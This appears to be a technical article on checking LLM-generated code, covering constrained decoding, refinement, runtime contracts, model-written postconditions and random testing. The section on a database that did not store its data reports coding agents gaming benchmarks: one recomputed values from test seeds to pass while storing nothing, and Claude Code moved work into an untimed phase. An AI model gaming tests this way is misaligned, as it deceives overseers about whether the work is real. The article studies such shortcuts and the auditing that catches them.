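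With Gemma 2 2B, the checker accepted the first token drawn 99.4 percent of the time. Checking still increased the median time per program by 39 percent on HumanEval and 52 percent on MBPP, with a checker written in unoptimized Python.

The checker that Mündler and colleagues used for these results covers only part of TypeScript. To imitate one that covers all of it, they kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constrained decoding only to replace the programs that didn't. The constraints therefore could not break a program that already worked. The constrained method also got a second attempt at each program that failed to compile, which the baseline didn't, so retrying alone may account for some of the gain.

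Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same checker and the same six models but applied the constraints to every program from the start. They generated about 100,000 programs, with ten repetitions at each of three temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens). The table shows some results at the lowest temperature, 0.1.

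| Model and benchmark | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, HumanEval | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |

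Unconstrained generation gave more correct programs for every model, benchmark and temperature, although two of the differences were not statistically significant.

In most of these rows, the constrained programs even compiled less often, although the method is supposed to guarantee compilation. The guarantee applies only to programs that the model finishes. Biagiola and colleagues stopped each run after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens, and between 2 and 12 percent of the constrained runs hit one of these limits, compared with almost none of the unconstrained runs. Unfinished programs don't fully explain the results, because among the Qwen programs on HumanEval that compiled, about 84 percent were correct without constraints and 80 percent with them.

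### How an incomplete checker misleads the model

One HumanEval problem asks how many even and odd palindromes there are up to n. In the unconstrained solution that Biagiola and colleagues examine, the program calls a helper function `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker doesn't. Once the model has written `is`, the checker blocks `Palindrome`, so the model writes `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. It then tries to put the missing logic into a helper called `isN`, which the program never calls. The resulting program is well typed but incorrect. On other problems, the model repeats the same text until it runs out of time.

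By the definition of the prefix language, the checker was wrong to reject this program, because a program that has just called `isPalindrome` can still become valid if the function is defined later. The checker would have wrongly rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints.

An incomplete checker pushes the model into code it would otherwise almost never write, an effect Biagiola and colleagues call incompleteness bias. They measured it by computing the model's probability for each finished program. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable on 22 percent of the problems and more probable on only 2 percent. On problems that both methods solved, there was practically no difference.

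Checking token by token can be damaging, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model writes `is` with probability 0.9 and otherwise starts a different solution that the checker accepts. After `is`, it writes `Palindrome`, which the checker rejects, with probability 0.99 and `NaN`, which the checker accepts, with probability 0.01. If a developer lets the model finish each program and then discards the rejected ones, the remaining programs are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the total with `isNaN` and 0.1 with the other solution, so about 8 percent of them use `isNaN`. With constrained decoding, 90 percent do, because the checker accepts `is` as the possible start of a valid program and the loop never goes back to change it.

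Constrained decoding also gives the model no explanation when it rejects a token. A compiler would report an undefined name to an agent, but here the decoder picks a different token and the model has to continue from it. So even a check on a single token, the most local check possible, can give the model very little information about what was wrong.

One remedy is to train the model to write code that the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 2B this way with reinforcement learning, using problems on which the checker had rejected more than 90 percent of the solutions. The reward was 1 if the checker accepted a program and 0 otherwise. On HumanEval, Qwen's constrained score rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below the 82.0 percent it reached without constraints. Gemma's constrained score came close to its unconstrained score, but only because the unconstrained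 score fell from 35.7 to 32.8 percent. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, which was the same for any well-typed program, even a wrong one. The test included the training problems, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

The other remedy is a complete checker, which is hard to build for TypeScript. The experiment instead used TOML, a simple configuration file format, and enforced only its grammar. The models had to produce 100 files from descriptions.

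| Share of files exactly right | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Grammar without comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Grammar without the optional space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but did not help the largest. Forbidding comments did no harm, but forbidding the optional space before an equals sign reduced the largest model's score to almost nothing, mostly because it ran out of time. A programmer would quickly get used to writing `name= 1`. It is therefore hard to predict from the rules alone which gaps in a checker will lower a model's score.

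### Stronger models

Both TypeScript studies used models from 2023 and 2024 that are small by current standards, and neither tested a frontier model. Outsiders mostly can't use constrained decoding on frontier models because, as Mündler and colleagues point out, commercial services return the chosen tokens without the full list of probabilities. The companies that run these services can, and some already use it to guarantee output in the JSON data format.

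The available evidence suggests that strong models have little to gain. On the TOML files, the 80-billion-parameter model made syntax errors in only 0.2 percent of cases, apart from runs that timed out, so there was almost nothing for the grammar to correct. Mündler and colleagues expected more room for improvement on harder tasks and in rarer languages, and cited compilation error rates of 40 to 60 percent in OCaml and Haskell for the leading models of early 2025. In Endoh's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always succeeded in both languages, but it could compile and correct its code, so we can't tell from this how often its first attempt was well typed.

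An agent that can run the compiler already has a complete checker that explains the errors it finds. Constrained decoding replaces it with an incomplete checker that gives no explanations, which makes more sense when there is no second attempt. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) of Netflix wrote *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* with video games and robots in mind, where some generated code has to work the first time. Their method for sLua, a typed variant of the scripting language Lua, also tracks which variables exist at each point in the program.

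*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) raises the more basic objection that constrained decoding removes ill-typed programs but doesn't help the model understand types, so it may even worsen the choice among the well-typed ones. The paper proposes that the model instead produce a sequence of decisions, each accompanied by the relevant types, and that a separate system build the program from them. Refinement divides the work much as this does, but uses full specifications instead of types.

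### Refinement, one gap at a time

Refinement starts, as in the array-search example, with a gap between a precondition and a postcondition. The notation `x:[pre, post]` stands for such a gap. The code that fills it must terminate and may change only the variable x. A program Q refines a program P, written P ⊑ Q, if Q allows only behaviour that P also allows. Development is then a chain from the specification to finished code:

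specification ⊑ version 1 ⊑ version 2 ⊑ … ⊑ code

If every refinement step is valid, the code satisfies the specification. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) explains that this works for large programs because refining one small piece is safe wherever it appears, so the rest of the program doesn't need to be checked again.

A fixed set of laws says which links are allowed. Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024) list the classic ones in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*. In simplified form, four of them are:

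- Assignment: `x = E` can fill the gap `x:[pre, post]` if `pre` implies `post` with E written in place of x.
- Sequence: the gap can become `x:[pre, mid]` followed by `x:[mid, post]`, for any condition `mid`.
- Choice: the gap can become an if-statement with condition G. Its first branch is a gap that may assume G, and its second a gap that may assume that G is false.
- Loop: a gap that starts with an invariant true, and must end with it still true and G false, can become a loop that runs while G is true. The body is a gap that must preserve the invariant and reduce some quantity that can't go on falling forever.

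The system has the model choose a law and supply the missing parts, such as E or G. Automatic provers then check the law's condition. If the check fails, the model gets the error message, along with a counterexample if there is one, and tries again. After several failures, the system goes back a step and has the model choose another law.

The example program finds the square root of N to within a margin e. The postcondition requires two numbers x and y such that x² ≤ N < y² and y ≤ x + e, so the root lies between them. The model first applies the sequence law to split the program into two parts, with x² ≤ N < y² as the middle condition. It fills in the first part with x = 0 and y = N + 1, and the provers confirm that 0 ≤ N < (N + 1)² whenever N is not negative. The second part becomes a loop that runs while y is greater than x + e. Each pass computes the midpoint of x and y. If the midpoint's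 square is greater than N, the program moves y to the midpoint. Otherwise it moves x there, so the root stays between them.

When GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot wrote this program in one go, both used N as the upper limit of the search. That fails for numbers below 1, since the square root of 0.25, for example, is 0.5. In the refinement, the check would reject the same mistake at the first assignment, because N < N² is false for such numbers.

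On 157 HumanEval problems with formal specifications, the system produced 150 programs that passed both the original tests and a set about 80 times larger. GPT-4, given the same specifications but no refinement, passed the original tests on 148 problems and the larger set on 142. Given only the English descriptions, it passed the larger set on 128 of 164 problems. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a formal specification. People had to check every specification, because GPT-4 had translated only 115 of the 157 correctly. Where the provers couldn't show that a loop terminates, Cai and colleagues still counted the program as partially correct, which is as much as Hoare's original rules could prove.

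### Newer models on small gaps

In the Karlsruhe group's version of the method, a developer chooses the loops, branches and conditions, and the model fills only the remaining gaps with assignments or method calls. Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues tested this in *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering* on 57 gaps from 15 Java methods. Four models attempted each gap ten times, and the verifier KeY tried to prove each answer correct. The last three columns count failed runs out of 570.

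| Model | Proved correct | Correct, including unproved | Empty answers | Faulty references to objects | Other wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 80.7% | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 74.9% | 12 | 68 | 63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.9% | 74.2% | 95 | 29 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.4% | 72.6% | 124 | 6 | 26 |

The second column adds answers that the researchers judged correct but KeY couldn't prove, all of them calls to a recursive factorial function. The group's previous tool, which searches for code with a conventional solver, filled 6 of the 57 gaps.

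These rates are surprisingly low for models that can write whole programs, since many of the gaps need only an assignment or two. The set-up probably explains a good part of this. The prompt asked for bare code in a fixed format, and the models never saw KeY's error messages or got a second attempt. Two thirds of GPT-5.5's failures were empty answers, which are weak evidence about its ability to program.

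Asking the same model again would not have helped much, because the model filled most gaps correctly in either all ten runs or none. Asking a different model might have helped, since Claude failed all 30 runs on two of the methods that add an element to a list, while Gemini got all 30 right. A developer who has a verifier can safely use whichever answer passes, and a wrong answer leaves the gap unfilled without adding a bug to the program.

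Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) leave more of the design to the model in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*. In their system for designing digital circuits, a model first turns the written requirements into a formal contract. It then proposes the invariants, case distinctions and values that the refinement needs. Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, checks each proposal before the system applies it.

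One of their examples is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, a and b, by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. The contract requires that the greatest common divisor of a and b never changes. To ensure progress, the model might also require a + b to fall in every clock cycle. Dafny would return a counterexample in which a and b are equal, since no change can then lower their sum and still preserve the divisor. The system then backtracks, and the model splits the task into three cases, requiring the sum to fall only while the numbers differ. Constrained decoding lacks this kind of local feedback, which shows the model what went wrong and lets the system undo the earlier choice.

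The method produced only slightly more designs that pass tests than a single plain request to the same model. On 210 benchmark problems without known defects, it passed 202 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 201 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 198 and 200 for the plain request. It used 6 times as many tokens with Flash and 13 times as many with Argon. But every finished design comes with a proof that it satisfies its contract, which can be valuable in hardware, where correcting a mistake may cost millions of dollars. Li and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2 percent of generated designs that passed all the tests in one well-known benchmark failed formal verification.

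Li and colleagues also found nine problems whose tests contradicted the written requirements. Their refinement system passed none of these, as it should. Two other systems, which had access to the tests while they worked, passed between four and eight. When the researchers rewrote the requirements to agree with the tests, the refinement system passed six. It follows whatever contract it is given, so an engineer still needs to check that the contract matches what the customer asked for.

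## Runtime assertions on entry and exit

A program can check its contract every time it runs, even if no one has proved that the code satisfies it. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer built this idea into Eiffel, a programming language he began designing in 1985, and called it design by contract. It treats Hoare's conditions as an agreement between a function and the code that calls it. The caller must ensure that the precondition holds on entry, and if it does, the function must ensure that the postcondition holds when it returns. A contract can also include an invariant, a condition on an object's data that must hold before and after every call from outside, though a method may break it briefly while it runs.

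The contract determines which code is at fault when a condition fails. Binary search, for example, finds a value in a list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it, so its precondition is that the list is in order. If a program calls it on `[3, 1, 2]`, the precondition fails and the caller is at fault. If the list was in order and the function returns the wrong position, the postcondition fails and the function is at fault. If a class keeps its data in a sorted list and one of its methods leaves the list out of order, the invariant fails and the class is at fault. This all assumes that the contract is right, because a mistaken assertion can stop a correct program.

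### A contract for the sorters

In Python, a developer can put the contract in a small function around the generated one:

```python
from collections import Counter

def checked_sort(xs):
    assert all(isinstance(x, int) for x in xs)      # precondition
    before = list(xs)
    ys = generated_sorter(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))  # ascending order
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(before)           # same elements, same counts
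    return ys
```

`Counter` counts how often each number occurs. Without the copy in `before`, a bad sorter could pass the check by emptying the caller's list and returning an empty list, since the two would have the same contents.

As with the refinement types, a condition on order alone lets the empty and deduplicating sorters through, and the assertion about contents catches them. Only one list of integers has given contents and is in ascending order, so the two assertions together stop any sorter on any input where its answer is wrong:

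| Input | Empty | Identity | Deduplicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | correct | correct | correct |
| `[1, 2]` | stopped | correct | correct |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | stopped | stopped | correct |
| `[3, 1, 3, 2]` | stopped | stopped | stopped |

The deduplicating sorter could therefore run for months without failing. When the first list with a repeated number arrives, the program stops instead of passing on a list that is too short.

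### The guarantee and its price

If the assertions run, no call returns a value that violates them. They check a Hoare triple for one execution at a time, whereas a machine-checked proof establishes the same conditions for all inputs in advance. Assertions guarantee nothing about inputs the program has not yet received or paths it has not yet taken. They don't guarantee termination either, because a function that loops forever never reaches its postcondition.

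A failed assertion normally stops the program or the current request, so assertions don't keep a service running. They also don't undo what the program has already done. If a payment function charges a card and then fails its postcondition, the customer has still paid.

Assertions also take time. The sorter's two exit assertions each go through the list about once, which is little work compared with sorting. But checking the precondition of binary search takes far more work than the search itself. Searching a million numbers takes about 20 steps, while confirming that they are in order takes 999,999 comparisons, or about 50,000 times as many.

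For this reason, and because users may mind a crash more than a small error, developers often turn assertions off in production. Python drops every `assert` statement when run with the option `-O`, C compilers remove them if the programmer defines `NDEBUG`, and Java ignores them unless someone turns them on. Once assertions are off, they no longer guarantee anything, and only the evidence they gave during testing remains. A team can compromise by keeping the fast assertions on and running the slow ones on a sample of calls.

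### Measuring how good an assertion is

An assertion that is always true never stops a correct program and never catches a wrong one. Researchers therefore measure whether an assertion accepts correct behaviour and also what share of deliberately broken programs, known as mutants, it catches. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, defined both measures for postconditions that models write from plain descriptions, a task they named nl2postcond. A postcondition counts as correct if it holds for a trusted program on every test input. Its score is then

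score = (mutants that violate it on at least one test input) / (all mutants)

With the three wrong sorters as the mutants and `[3, 1, 3, 2]` as the only test input, the scores are:

| Postcondition | Accepts a correct sorter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a list | yes | 0/3 |
| In ascending order | yes | 1/3 |
| As long as the input | yes | 2/3 |
| In ascending order and as long as the input | yes | 3/3 |
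| In ascending order, with the same contents | yes | 3/3 |
| Each element larger than the one before | no | none |

The fourth postcondition would accept a sorter that returns only zeros, but it still gets a perfect score because none of the mutants does this. The score therefore depends on which mutants are used. Papers in this area call a postcondition that catches every mutant "complete", which is confusing because verification researchers call a check "sound" if it accepts no wrong program.

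Endres and colleagues generated realistic mutants by having GPT-3.5 write 200 ordinary solutions to each problem, and 200 more with instructions to include an error. They kept the solutions that failed the tests in different ways. The model's natural mistakes were harder to catch than the ones it made on request.

### How well models write postconditions

Endres and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the English descriptions of 164 short Python problems. When they asked for a postcondition that covered the whole function, 63 percent of the postconditions accepted the correct program, and those caught 85 percent of the mutants on average. When they asked for one aspect of the function, 77 percent accepted the correct program, but those caught only 52 percent of the mutants. Nearly half of the 900 postconditions they examined by hand included a type check, such as "the result is an integer". Postconditions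 with type checks caught 27 percent of the mutants, while those that equated part of the result with a formula caught 89 percent. The models' postconditions caught 64 of 525 historical bugs from Java projects.

Postconditions are harder to write for code from real projects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) contains 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects, with about 24 mutants of each method. It counts a set of postconditions as complete only if the set accepts the correct code and catches every mutant.

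| Model | Material given | Accepts correct code | Also catches every mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | description | 43.4% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | description and code | 52.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | description | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | description and code | 65.0% | 23.7% |

These models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. Some failures also had little to do with understanding the method. In a sample of 50 rejected sets, 54 percent failed because the model misused the specification language. In Java, `\old` gives the value an expression had on entry, as `before` does in the sorting contract, and a typical mistake was to apply it to variables that didn't exist yet. A short guide to the notation raised the share of Claude's sets that accepted correct code from 62.9 to 81.4 percent, but the share that also caught every mutant rose only from 20.7 to 28.3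 percent.

Another 34 percent of the rejected sets included a requirement that neither the description nor the code supported. According to one description, a function would remove repeated and trailing underscores from a name, but Claude's postcondition also required that the name not start with an underscore.

Most postconditions that accepted the correct code but missed a mutant constrained the returned value too loosely. For a function that computes the distance between two points, Claude's postcondition required a nonnegative decimal number that is zero only when the points are the same. A mutant that started its sum at one instead of zero passed this check for any two different points. GPT-5 caught the mutant by writing out the distance formula in its postcondition.

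GPT-5's solution is close to writing the function twice. Sorting suits contracts because checking the result is much simpler than sorting the list, so a model could easily write a correct contract for a faulty sorting function. For a distance or a tax calculation, the full postcondition may be the same formula as the program, and a model that writes both may well make the same mistake in each.

Access to the code helped in Zhang and Zhai's experiment, but that code was correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) could confirm a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs when the code was wrong, and some of the other specifications described the buggy behavior.

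Published rates of correct postconditions may also be somewhat too high, because they depend on tests. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models, the newest from early 2025, to write complete postconditions for 40 tasks. Their handwritten tests ran every branch of the correct programs, but adding automatically generated tests showed that 9.6 percent of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet postconditions that had seemed correct were wrong. No model solved all 40 tasks, and there was one task that no model solved.

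Prasetya and colleagues also distinguish postconditions that are too strong from those that are too weak. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, "the result is in the list, at least as large as every element, and not negative" is too strong, since it rejects the right answer, -2, for `[-5, -2, -10]`. "The result is at least as large as every element" is too weak, since it accepts 20 for `[5, 2, 10]`. A postcondition that is too weak is more dangerous because it can let a wrong result pass unnoticed, whereas one that is too strong causes a false alarm that a developer can investigate and fix.

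### Catching bad translations

Some errors come from ambiguity in the English description. In one problem used by Endres and colleagues, the function must remove duplicates from a list. GPT-4 wrote one postcondition that fits keeping a single copy of each number and another that fits removing every number that occurs more than once. The programmer wanted the second behavior, so `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` should become `[1, 3, 4]`.

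*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that filters translations of English sentences into assertions. In the paper's example, the English sentence states that after a method inserts an element into a list at a valid index, the list holds the new element at that position. One candidate assertion treated an index as valid only if it was less than the length of the list, which leaves out insertion at the end.

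Monty has a model write several candidate assertions and translate each back into English, then compares each translation with the original sentence clause by clause. It also runs the code on generated inputs to check which assertions hold. Because the code may be wrong, it keeps both the best assertion that the code satisfies and the best one that the code violates. If both look plausible, it finds a concrete case on which they differ and has the programmer choose the correct outcome.

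For the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the filtering raised the share of returned answers that were correct from 75 to 91.6 percent on one set of assertions about Java classes, and from 64 to 85 percent on another. In these experiments, a program that knew the right assertion answered Monty's questions, whereas a real programmer would sometimes answer wrongly.

### Giving the contract to the model

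A developer can show the model the contract before it writes any code, or wait until the code fails and then show the model how it failed. Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, tried both with StruSpec, which checks programs written in Strudel, a browser-based language for composing music. Nobody can write a postcondition for good music, but many requests include exact conditions, such as a tempo of 120 beats per minute, a drum beat on every quarter of a cycle and four bass notes per cycle. StruSpec runs the program for a fixed number of cycles and compares the notes with the contract. If it lacks the evidence to decide, it reports the result as unknown.

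The code in Ding's main example includes `late(1/8)`, which delays every drum beat by an eighth of a cycle. The program compiles and plays but breaks the contract. Of 4,000 programs that four models wrote, 81 percent compiled but only 16 percent satisfied every condition. The 16 percent figure is low partly because the system required exact track names.

Giving the models the contract before the first attempt made them do worse, on 2,400 attempts for each condition:

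| Material given | Satisfied the contract |
|---|---|
| Request only | 23.17% |
| Request and correct contract | 18.67% |
| Request and automatically extracted contract | 17.54% |

The requests already stated every condition, so the contract added no information. Ding suggests that the models had to reconcile two versions of the same requirements and translate the longer one back into short code, but did not test this explanation. The extracted contracts did almost as well as the correct ones, even though only 46 of the 600 had the same meaning, so the harm probably came more from the format than from the content.

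The effect was also uneven. With the correct contract, models met the tempo conditions 15.6 percentage points less often, but met the timing and pitch conditions 8.8 and 4.1 points more often. GPT-5.6-terra lost 11.8 points overall, while GLM-5.2 lost nothing. The contract's notation for tempo, which separates beats from cycles, may have confused some models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against contracts in prompts generally, and it didn't cover vague requests, where a contract would add information.

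Contracts were more useful after a failure. Ding took 600 programs that had failed and gave a model three chances to repair each one, with either a general message about the failure or detailed feedback. The detailed feedback listed the violated condition, the note that broke it, the expected value, the code responsible and the conditions that already held. GLM-5.2 repaired 31 programs with the general message and 96 with the detailed feedback, and DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 26 and 115. StruSpec ran every repaired program again and checked the whole contract, so a model couldn't fix a wrong bass note by deleting the bass. Most programs stayed broken. For 142 of them, neither kind of feedback could have worked, because the contract named a track that the system did not provide.

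It is less clear which part of the detailed message helped. In a separate experiment with 600 inserted faults and one attempt at each, the model repaired 85.0 percent when the message left out both the offending note and its location in the code, and 84.2 percent when it included both. The faults were easy, which left little room for improvement. But the result counts against the simplest argument for local feedback, that the model mainly needs to know where the mistake is. Knowing which condition failed and getting several checked attempts may matter more.

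### Monitoring generated programs while they run

Assertions can keep checking a program on real inputs after its release, when testing has ended. Bernhard Aichernig and Klaus Havelund have proposed monitoring generated programs in this way. A monitor compares a record of events from the running program with a specification. It can check conditions that span many calls, such as "the program never writes to a file after closing it", which are awkward to express as a postcondition of any single function.

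*Effective LLM-Driven Code Generation with PYTHONESS* (Levin, Gwilt and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar plan for individual functions. In Pythoness, the developer writes a description and tests above an empty Python function. When the program first calls the function, a model writes the code, and Pythoness keeps it only if it passes the tests. Levin and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to the function's real inputs, to catch cases nobody had thought to test, but their prototype did not yet do so.

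Monitoring generated code makes sense because a violation reveals an input that testing missed, which a developer can give to an agent as a counterexample. Until the code is fixed, the program can switch to a trusted but slower version if one exists. For instance, `checked_sort` could return `sorted(before)` whenever the generated sorter breaks its contract, and the service would continue with an occasional slow call. Without a trusted version, the program can only stop or continue with a value known to be wrong.

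Some programs call a language model while they run, so part of their behaviour has no source code to type-check or prove correct. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) applies contracts to these calls and grades each condition by how firmly the program enforces it. Suppose a model may use only certain tools. If the developer only writes this rule in the prompt, nothing checks it. If the program inspects each reply and rejects any that names another tool, the condition works like a runtime assertion. The strongest option is never to connect the other tools, so the model cannot use them.

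## Unit tests, random tests and what a pass is worth

An assertion catches a bug only when the program receives an input that triggers the bug. Testers supply inputs before release, and how they choose them determines what a pass establishes.

An example-based unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer, as in `assert sorter([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]`. A deterministic sorter that passes this test sorts that list correctly but could still fail on other lists, although whoever wrote the test probably meant it to stand for many. Keefer (2026), in *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, calls such tests "falsely general". One example checks that a registry limited to three users accepts Alice, Bob and Charlie and then refuses David, even though neither the names nor the number three matters.

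A property-based test states the general rule and leaves the inputs to a library. It needs a property, a generator of valid inputs and an oracle, as Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. With the Python library Hypothesis, a test of a sorter looks like this:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

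@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sorter(xs):
    ys = sorter(list(xs))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The two assertions are the same as in `checked_sort`. When one of them fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that still fails, which is called shrinking. For the deduplicating sorter it would end up with something like `[0, 0]`, which makes the bug easy for a programmer or an agent to see.

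Fuzzing also generates inputs, usually in much larger numbers, and many fuzzers alter earlier inputs to reach code that hasn't run yet. But a fuzzer typically detects only crashes, hangs and memory errors. None of the three wrong sorters crashes, so they would all pass. If the fuzzer calls `checked_sort` instead, a wrong answer causes a crash, and the fuzzer is in effect running a property-based test.

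| Test | Empty | Identity | Deduplicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test on `[3, 1, 2]` | fails | fails | passes |
| Unit test on `[3, 1, 3, 2]` | fails | fails | fails |
| Fuzzing for crashes | passes | passes | passes |
| Ascending order, on 100 random lists | passes | fails | passes |
| Order and contents, on 100 lists of ten numbers from 1 to 10 | fails | fails | fails |
| Order and contents, on 100 lists of ten numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 | fails | fails | almost always passes |

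The last two tests check the same property and differ only in the generator. Ten random numbers from 1 to 10 nearly always include a repeat, while ten from 1 to a million include one about 45 times in a million. Keefer points out that libraries like Hypothesis deliberately generate duplicate values for this reason.

### The arithmetic of random tests

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The program passes every test with probability

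(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 3/n, this comes to about 5 percent. So if the failure rate were 3/n or more, a clean run would happen at most about one time in 20, and one can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. (This describes how often the method misleads people. It isn't a 95 percent probability that a particular program is good.)

| Random tests passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a bug that one input in a million triggers |
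|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5% |

Very rare bugs can matter. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it when given the key. One version returned half-written data about once in 225 million reads. A test of a million random reads would have a 99.6 percent chance of missing that bug, but a service performing a million reads a second would hit it roughly every four minutes. Liu and colleagues caught it because their test runs included up to about a billion checks.

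The bound of 3/n holds only if testers draw inputs the way users will. The deduplicating sorter has an 87 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests on lists of ten numbers up to a million. The tester would conclude that the sorter fails on fewer than 0.1 percent of lists, which is true for lists like those tested. But a teacher who used it to sort ten grades on a scale of 1 to 6 would get a wrong answer every time, since ten such grades must include a repeat.

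The bound also assumes that the program doesn't depend on the tests. Suppose an agent writes 20 different programs, each of which fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. Each program has only a 5 percent chance of passing 600 random tests, but if their failures are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes, and the agent will keep that one. Failure messages make this worse by giving the agent information about the tests. In the extreme case, a program could pass every test by storing the expected answers and still fail on all other inputs.

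One remedy is to draw new inputs when the agent has finished. This takes almost no work with a property-based test because, unlike with new unit tests, nobody has to work out the expected answers. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also recommends holding back some inputs for a final evaluation. Once the agent has seen the results on those inputs and revised its code, they no longer provide independent evidence either. New inputs don't help if the program exploits a pattern that the generator puts into all of them.

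### A database that did not store its data

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, November 2026) reports a case of this kind from a talk by the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica. An agent made a database about six times faster and passed all the tests, but the database no longer stored the data.

The May paper by Liu, Stoica and colleagues gives the original account. Their system, Jitskit, has agents repeatedly redesign a key-value store to make it faster, and tests every version. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed suddenly jumped. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the function that reads data. The agent had detected that the benchmark computes every value from its key and a small seed, so its program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The returned bytes were always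 correct, so the tests passed, and the whole workload fitted in memory because the program never stored the values.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped. By the arithmetic above, a billion passes would limit the failure rate to at most three in a billion, yet this program would fail on almost any value a real user might store.

Krentsel and colleagues, from the same group, find two gaps here. The written requirements never stated that the store must keep arbitrary values, and the test values were predictable, unlike those in real use. The first gap is debatable. In the original paper's example specification, a read returns the last value written. If that holds for every possible value, it already rules out the trick, so the specification was adequate and the generator was at fault.

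Liu and colleagues fixed this by putting hidden randomness into the values on every run and adding tests, such as restarting the store, that force it to keep real data. They also gave Jitskit an auditor, an agent that periodically reads the code for shortcuts and writes tests against them. In one case, using requests recorded at Meta, the coding agent had left out the hash function that normally spreads keys over a table, because the recorded keys happened to be consecutive whole numbers. The auditor added a test that scrambled the keys in a way hidden from the coding agent. The agent had to use a real hash function, which made the store 17 percent slower.

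For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran plain Claude Code with the same model and number of rounds but without the auditor or Jitskit's planning and criticism. It took shortcuts on at least four of the 18 configurations. In one, it moved part of the work into a phase that the benchmark didn't time.

Jitskit's own stores passed every test, including the auditor's, and still weren't ready for production. None of the designs reclaimed disk space, because the speed benchmark lasted only 30 seconds, too short to fill the disk. One design silently dropped writes in a case labeled "extremely rare" in a code comment.

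### Accepted programs that were wrong

Researchers can measure how much a pass overstates correctness by running more tests on programs that have already passed. In 2023, the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. In the refinement experiment by Cai and colleagues, a test set of that size rejected about 4 percent of the programs that GPT-4 had written directly from formal specifications and that had passed the original tests.

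The gap is larger on real projects. SWE-bench gives an agent an issue from an open-source Python project and checks its patch with hidden tests that came with the human fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which engineers screened for quality. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the Verified tests, written by 30 leading agents, and used GPT-5 to write more tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for each issue, then added tests for code around the fix that no test had run. Finally, it wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and wrote tests to catch them.

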